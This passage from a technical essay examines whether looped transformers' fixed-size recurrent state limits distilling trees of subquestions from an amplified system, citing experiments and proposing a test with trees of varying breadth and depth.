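The second vector helped more as the number of iterations grew. Song and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with the second vector and one without, for every number of iterations from three to seven. The second vector lowered perplexity by about 0.14 with three iterations and by 0.30 with seven. A longer loop has more intermediate results to preserve, so the benefit would be expected to grow if the plain state limited the model. However, the experiments stopped at seven iterations, and the depth-first schedules for even a modest tree take hundreds.

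The 410-million-parameter model's vectors have 1,024 numbers. Song and colleagues found that a second vector half as long kept most of the gain, and one with 128 numbers still did better than none. As with MeSH, having separate storage seems to matter more than its size.

Song and colleagues also tested how long the contents of the second vector remain useful. In the trained seven-iteration model, they replaced the vector at one point with its value from one iteration earlier, adjusted to the usual scale. Perplexity rose only from 9.04 to 9.08. But when they froze the vector after its third update and reused it in all later iterations, perplexity rose to 18.41. The model therefore needs to keep updating the vector, rather than filling it once and reading it later. The old contents may still have been useful, though, because freezing the vector also prevents it from storing any new results.

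Adding the second vector increased the time to generate each token by 1.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for adding a fifth iteration to the plain loop. Song and colleagues don't report how well the 1.4-billion-parameter plain loop predicts text with that fifth iteration, so it remains unclear which change improves prediction more for the time it adds.

### Giving the input back at every iteration

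A designer can also reduce what the state has to hold, without enlarging it, by giving the loop the question again at every iteration. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, adding the loop's starting state back in after every iteration lowered the 410-million-parameter model's perplexity from 9.35 to 9.19, while MeSH's full buffer lowered it to 9.09. The starting state never changes, so it doesn't count as recurrent state. Adding it back therefore achieved about 60% of MeSH's gain without any extra room for new results.

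Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tested the same idea on several kinds of task. Their models have 730 million parameters and were trained on 336 billion tokens. One, based on the recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, runs eight ordinary layers, then loops through 12 shared layers eight times, then runs eight more ordinary layers. The researchers trained this model with and without supplying the input at each iteration.

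| Test | Without the input (%) | With the input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied hard tasks with worked examples | 48.3 | 54.9 |
| Questions about a passage | 39.0 | 40.4 |
| Programming, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 34.2 |
| Programming, MBPP+ | 43.1 | 47.4 |
| School maths | 62.0 | 59.5 |
| Harder maths | 32.8 | 29.2 |

The input helped most on tasks where the model has to follow examples or specifications in the prompt, but accuracy fell on both maths tests. If the state had been too full for the intermediate steps of a calculation, no longer having to hold the question should have helped there too. The losses are small, however, amounting to 18 of the 500 problems on the harder test.

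Huang and colleagues also compared ordinary looped models with versions that have separate high-level and low-level states, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The separate states made the models more complicated but brought no reliable gain, whereas Song and colleagues' second vector did help. The high-level and low-level states divide the calculation into a slow part and a fast part, while Song and colleagues' gate lets the model keep individual numbers unchanged for as long as they are useful. Adding state seems to help when it makes it easier to keep a result, and two states that the model constantly recomputes may not do that.

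### An experiment with trees

None of these studies varies a tree's breadth b, depth D and answer length m independently of the state. Pointer chasing comes closest, because k sets how many positions the model has to track. But the chains never join, so the model doesn't have to combine answers, and every chain has four hops. For Sudoku and ordinary text, nobody knows how many partial results a model has to hold at once, or therefore how much state would be too little.

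The task with the definitions would suit a proper test, because an experimenter could build full trees of any breadth and depth, set m by choosing how many values a variable can take, and train compressed loops with different numbers of slots and iterations. For b = 3 and D = 6, the schedules' predictions range from 7 iterations for a loop with room for 729 answers to 607 for one with room for 13. If smaller loops succeeded when they ran for the predicted number of iterations, the extra iterations would be making up for the smaller state in practice as well as in theory. If they failed however long they ran, either the state would be too small or training would have failed to produce the schedule. Setting the weights by hand, as Ito and colleagues did for their bracket-solving loop, could help distinguish these two explanations.

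Changing only m, the length of each answer, would show whether bits or registers are the limit. Suppose a loop can handle 13 three-bit answers, and the experimenter doubles the answers' length. If bits are the limit, the loop should handle only about half as many. If registers are the limit, and each can keep track of one answer whatever its length, as in pointer chasing, the number should stay about the same.

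The long schedules, which need little state, would be the hardest to test. Zhang's loops ran for 16 iterations, those of Song and colleagues ran for at most seven, and Sapunov trained his with at most 18. With so few iterations, a loop working on the tree with b = 3 and D = 6 would have to hold hundreds of answers at once, so it could not run those schedules.

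## What training on an amplified system's answers would teach the loop

A depth-first schedule helps only if training can find it, and the question-answer pairs used in distillation don't specify the order in which to work through the subquestions or what to keep in memory. What the loop learns depends on which questions the trainer includes and whether the trainer also scores the loop's intermediate states.

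### Three training signals

In the small example where x = f(y, z), with y = 1, z = 6 and x = 4, a trainer could use any of three signals:

- **Root answers only.** The model gets the question about x and feedback on the answer 4.
- **Answers to every subquestion, as separate examples.** The model also gets the questions about y and z, each as an example of its own, with feedback on the answers 1 and 6.
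- **Supervised states.** While the model works on x, the trainer also scores its state. After one iteration, for instance, the values of y and z should be readable from it.

Christiano and colleagues used separate examples. This works only if the training questions include the subquestions, so they chose the questions accordingly. For example, in the permutation task, they picked the number of binary digits in k at random. This made small values of k, which larger questions depend on, common in training.

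Supervising the states would take much more work. The record of how the expert answered a question covers only one level of splitting. To supervise a loop through a whole tree, the trainer would have to expand every subquestion in turn. With b = 3, that means 1,093 questions per training example for D = 6 and 797,161 for D = 12. The trainer would also have to pick a schedule in advance, because the level-by-level and depth-first schedules put different answers in the state at the same iteration.

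### The 2018 experiments

The five toy tasks differed in how the hand-coded algorithm split a question. The last column shows how many times training queried that algorithm.

| Task | How the algorithm splits it | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a permutation k times | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable | Find the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
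| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step of the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Move to a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |

Training problems started at size 8 and grew, up to size 64, whenever the student X predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers. Each question took about twice as much computation as in ordinary supervised learning, because the amplified system first had to produce the answer. The amplified system was also slightly less accurate at a given depth than X was at the depth below, because it needed several of X's answers to be right.

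The published results are accuracies, which can't reveal whether X worked out y and z on its way to x.

### What loops learn from each signal

Looped models can learn to work in steps even from root answers alone. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained loops to follow eight links through a graph, with feedback only on the last node. In one example, a model with eight iterations mostly moved one node per iteration, and in another it mostly moved two. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on questions and final answers to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. On sums of 32 numbers, a single layer run once got none right, while a single layer run 12 times got 99.6 per cent right.

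Sesodia and colleagues trained their permutation loops on something close to separate examples for every subquestion. Training started with one hop along the cycle, gradually added longer walks and ended with an equal mix of 1 to 15 hops. In most successful runs, a model with 16 iterations took about one hop per iteration, while a model with four iterations took several hops in each. The researchers don't claim that the models would learn these steps without training on every length.

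After these models moved on from a node, though, it stayed clearly readable for only about two more iterations. Emulating a tree would require some answers to last much longer.

When y and z appear in separate examples, a model can use its whole state to work out each one. To answer a question about x, it has to preserve y while it works out z, and only the examples about x give it practice at this.

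State supervision could teach this directly, but forcing a loop to follow a schedule can prevent it from learning. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained loops to combine a sequence of rearrangements, such as swaps and rotations of five objects, and to give the combined result after each one. In some runs, they revealed one rearrangement per iteration and scored the model at every iteration on those revealed so far. These loops failed to learn a task that about a third of runs learned when all the rearrangements were visible from the start. The schedule controlled the input as well as the feedback, so the failure doesn't count against state supervision in general.

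A trainer can also leave the number of iterations per step open. *TraceViT* (2026) scores a loop's states on visual puzzles against the steps of a known solution. The states have to follow the steps in order, but the model may spend several iterations on one step. For a tree, the trainer would still have to decide which branch comes first, but not how many iterations each question takes.

Training can give a looped model feedback at every iteration without giving it feedback on intermediate answers. Ouro's training, for example, scores every iteration on predicting the same next token (*LEV*, 2026), so it doesn't reward the model for holding a partial result.

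### Storing answers in the weights

Answers the student has memorised in its weights take up no room in its recurrent state. Christiano and colleagues compare closely related methods, such as the one behind AlphaZero, to dynamic programming. A dynamic program saves the answer to each subproblem in a table for reuse, and in these methods the neural network replaces the table.

Suppose many questions about public transport depend on the usual cost of a kilometre of tram track. A student that has memorised the figure can supply it in one iteration instead of working through a branch about past projects. If the student could recall every answer four levels below the root, a tree with b = 3 and D = 6 would shrink to D = 4. The level-by-level schedule would then hold 81 answers instead of 729, and the depth-first schedule would hold 9 instead of 13.

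The weights nominally have plenty of room. At 16 bits each, the smaller Ouro model's 1.4 billion parameters hold 22.4 billion bits, nearly 700,000 times as many as one of its vectors. But the weights also have to hold everything else the model knows, and a looped model has fewer of them than an unlooped model of the same depth. Among language models trained by Saunshi and colleagues, one with 24 separate layers answered 11.2 per cent of questions that test memorised facts, while one with four layers looped six times answered 6.7 per cent. The looped model did better on simple reasoning tests, scoring 56.9 per cent against 47.5. A looped student may therefore be good at learning a method but relatively poor at memorising answers.

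Memorised answers don't help with new subquestions, or with subquestions whose answers depend on the particular root question. The 2018 tasks had such subquestions, because each problem came with a new random permutation, table or network. A table for f has 64 entries with eight possible values each, so there are 2¹⁹² possible tables, and the value of y can differ between them. X could store a method in its weights but not the answers. Similarly, for a new transport design, the usual cost of track can come from memory, but whether the second route serves enough people depends on the design.

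### Finding a shorter method

The student can also save room by finding a shorter method than the tree. In the pattern-matching task, a pattern with six blanks gives a tree of 127 questions, 64 of them in the bottom row. Because the prompt lists the function's non-zero values, a model could attend to all the matching entries and add them up at once, without storing a partial sum for any branch.

The same possibility matters for questions where the tree is hopelessly large. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics might split a question about some property of a molecule into the steps of a simulation, which could be much harder for a student to learn than the property itself. Christiano replied to this objection that the student only has to find whatever structure lets it predict the property, and doesn't have to do the quantum mechanics.

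He accepted that some of these structures would be opaque rules that happen to work and would need their own safety argument. He also thought the amplified system would probably have to reproduce or check most of the student's implicit work so the overseer could supervise it. A shortcut can therefore solve the memory problem but give the overseer a harder problem.

A shortcut also depends on some regularity. If f is a random table, the value of x generally depends on both y and z, and no simple rule predicts it from the list of definitions. On questions that rest on judgement, a shortcut may work for the usual transport designs but fail on an unusual one.

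### Why a depth-first schedule may be hard to learn

When a subquestion is new and has no shortcut, the student has to work through its branch, and a small state forces it towards the depth-first schedule. That schedule may be hard to learn through training because the student has to store some answers long before using them, up to 728 iterations in the tree with b = 3 and D = 6.

Training corrects a mistake by passing an error signal from the output back through every iteration to the one where the model stored the wrong thing. Over 728 iterations, this signal would shrink to about 0.07 per cent of its original size if each iteration passed on 99 per cent of it, and would grow about 1,400-fold if each iteration increased it by 1 per cent. Trainers often cut the signal off early. In the recurrent-depth model, it reached back only about eight iterations. Zhou and Lu conjecture that loops that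 do many steps between written tokens will be hard to train for a similar reason, since next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on those steps. They suggest supervising a few selected intermediate states.

Separate examples help by letting the student start with small trees. With b = 3, a depth-first schedule takes 4 iterations for one level of splitting, 13 for two and 40 for three. In a three-level tree, the student has to keep an answer for at most 26 iterations. Even after mastering such trees, it would have to keep some answers up to 28 times as long to handle six levels.

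Even chains of moderate length can be difficult. When Sesodia and colleagues doubled the size of the cycle to 32 nodes, so that 15 hops really took 15 steps, a loop with eight iterations learned the first six hops in one run out of three and at most one hop in the other two.

The number of iterations a loop runs in training also influences which schedule it learns. Zhang and colleagues trained loops that solved a sequence from start to end, advancing by a nearly constant number of items per iteration. That number matched the speed needed to finish within the iterations available. The table shows the results for rearrangements of four objects.

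| Training iterations per item | Items solved per iteration |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 1/4 | 4.00 |

If trees behave the same way, a trainer who allows few iterations will get a loop that needs a large state. With b = 3, D = 6 and only seven iterations, the student would have to hold 729 answers instead of 13. Its state could then be too small only because of the trainer's iteration limit.

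Two other findings by Zhang and colleagues are more encouraging for small states. Ordinary transformers tend to learn a method that solves these sequences in about log n rounds by merging neighbouring items in parallel. The looped models worked through the sequence serially instead, which suggests that reusing the same weights makes a model more likely to work serially.

The order of training also made a large difference. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a table showing the result of combining any two rearrangements has 14,400 entries. Loops never succeeded when they had to learn this table and chaining at the same time. When they mastered pairs first, all ten runs learned to chain them. Amplification follows a similar order, because the student learns the simplest questions first.

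Errors in stored answers are a further obstacle. Zhang and colleagues altered results that a loop had already worked out and checked whether it corrected them. One kind of model nearly always did, but in the other three the damage persisted at least 95 per cent of the time. A student like those three would carry a damaged answer through the rest of its schedule and combine it with correct ones.

### Moving written reasoning into a loop

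The closest experiment to distilling a tree uses written chains of reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to do school maths inside a loop instead of writing out its working. The model adds 150 vectors after the question, in six blocks of 25, updates them all together six times, and then writes only the answer.

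During training, each block must produce the tokens of one step from a written solution. The question's vectors stay the same throughout, so this is a compressed loop with a state of 150 vectors, regardless of the question's length.

The loop got 70.0 per cent of the problems right, compared with 71.5 per cent when the same model wrote out its steps and 38.3 per cent when it answered directly. The loop's reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast as writing the steps. The study also compared training signals.

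| Feedback in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.3 |
| Answer, and steps scored during the loop | 68.2 |
| Answer, and all steps scored after the last iteration | 70.0 |

Feedback on the steps helped, but the loop learned most of what it needed from the answers. Scoring the steps at the end worked at least as well as scoring them along the way, perhaps because the model could keep refining early steps while it worked on later ones. To score well at the end, the model must hold all the steps in its state at once, so scoring at the end teaches it to keep its intermediate results. This is practical here because nearly all the solutions have at most six steps.

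Fan and colleagues also varied the state and the number of iterations separately. Accuracy fell to 49.7 per cent with one vector per step instead of 25, and was 67.5 per cent with five. But the training shortens each written step to fit the number of vectors in its block, so models with smaller states also got less feedback. Accuracy was 14.6 per cent with 150 vectors and only two iterations, well below the model that answered directly. Too few iterations seem to have both disrupted training and limited the computation.

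### Running a loop beyond its trained depth

A student trained on small trees could handle larger ones if it had learned a step it can repeat. Some loops do learn such a step. Zhang and colleagues trained loops with about eight iterations and tested them on sequences of 32 rearrangements of four objects. The loops got 69 per cent of the results right after eight iterations and 97 per cent after 16, but 78 per cent after 48.

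However, the loops generalize only to a limited range of longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained four loops on 32-bit inputs from a public benchmark of running totals. Two of them solved nearly all 128-bit inputs, but none solved any 256-bit inputs. Liang and colleagues trained one of their relation-following models on inputs of up to 12 tokens. It kept the correct intermediate entity at every step on 15-token inputs, but did worse on longer ones.

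Large looped language models can also get worse when they run for longer. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, found that after eight iterations the smaller Ouro model's accuracy on school maths had dropped 20.47 per cent from its peak. They cut the drop to 8.26 per cent by fine-tuning the model with random numbers of iterations and a penalty that pushes its state towards a fixed point.

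Such a penalty may not suit a depth-first schedule. Near a stable fixed point, small differences between states shrink with every iteration, but storing an answer requires states that encode different answers to stay distinct.

A trainer may also choose too few iterations because the benefit of more doesn't show up on the training problems. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained looped transformers on final answers only. Accuracy on problems like those in training levelled off at around two iterations, but accuracy on problems outside the training range kept improving up to about 36.

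### What a shortage of state would look like

No published experiment seems to have distilled a tree of questions into a loop with a fixed-size state. If the size of the state is the limit, the student should match its teacher on narrow trees but not on broad ones, even when the broad trees have fewer questions. A tree with two subquestions per question and ten levels below the root has 2,047 questions, but a model working depth-first holds at most 11 answers at once. With ten subquestions per question and two levels below the root, the tree has only 111 questions, but the model has to hold up to 19 answers.

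Average accuracy could hide the problem. Suppose 95 per cent of the test questions have narrow trees. A student that gets 99 per cent of those right but only 40 per cent of the broad ones still scores 96 per cent overall. In the transport example, this student might handle simple comparisons well but lose the report on risk when a design raises many considerations at once.

Comparing the student with the amplified system can also be misleading, because the amplified system uses the student's answers to subquestions. Once the student gets broad subquestions wrong, the system combines those wrong answers, and the student learns to reproduce the result. The two could agree closely while both drift away from the answer that a full tree of correct answers would give. A test should compare the student with the fully expanded tree.

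### A test with trees of different breadth

The test could use the definitions task, with three-bit answers (m = 3) and functions of up to four variables. Each function would be a fixed random table, so the student can't find a shortcut. The tables for b = 2, 3 and 4 have 64, 512 and 4,096 entries. The largest is about the size of a 3,600-entry table that Zhang and colleagues' loops learned. The student would learn the tables first, on single-level trees.

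The prompt lists the bottom row of the tree, so the student only has to store answers for the rows above it. If one iteration can handle a whole row, the schedules have the following requirements.

| Tree | Questions above the bottom row | Fewest answers held | Iterations with that many | Answers held level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, D = 4 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| b = 3, D = 4 | 40 | 7 | 22 | 27 |
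| b = 4, D = 4 | 85 | 10 | 37 | 64 |
| b = 2, D = 7 | 127 | 7 | 95 | 64 |

The last tree is a control because it has more questions than the tree with b = 4 and takes longer, but needs less room. If a student succeeds on it and fails on the broad tree, the length of the schedule alone can't explain the failure.

The students would be compressed loops with slots of 64 numbers at 16 bits each, as in the pointer-chasing experiment. If each slot holds one answer and the student needs one more slot to keep track of its place in the tree, students with these values of M and T should be able to answer the following trees.

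| State size M | T = 7 | T = 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 slots (8,192 bits) | only b = 2, D = 4 | all except b = 4 |
| 12 slots (12,288 bits) | only b = 2, D = 4 | all |
| 72 slots (73,728 bits) | all | all |

In the top row, extra iterations make up for a small state on two of the trees but not on the broadest one. On the broadest tree, the 8-slot student should fail on its training questions too, and neither more examples nor more than 96 iterations should help.

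Training each student with all three signals would help distinguish a shortage of state from a failure to learn. If the 8-slot student fails on the tree with b = 3 when it gets only root answers, but succeeds when the trainer also supervises a 22-iteration schedule, it had enough state but had not found the schedule. If the 72-slot student also fails on the broad tree, the cause is probably the larger table or the training, and the test is weak evidence about state size.

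The 8-slot student might also succeed on the broad tree, since ten answers take only 30 bits. If it did, it would be either packing several answers into one slot or using a method that stores fewer answers. The experimenter could find out which by looking for the intermediate answers in its state.
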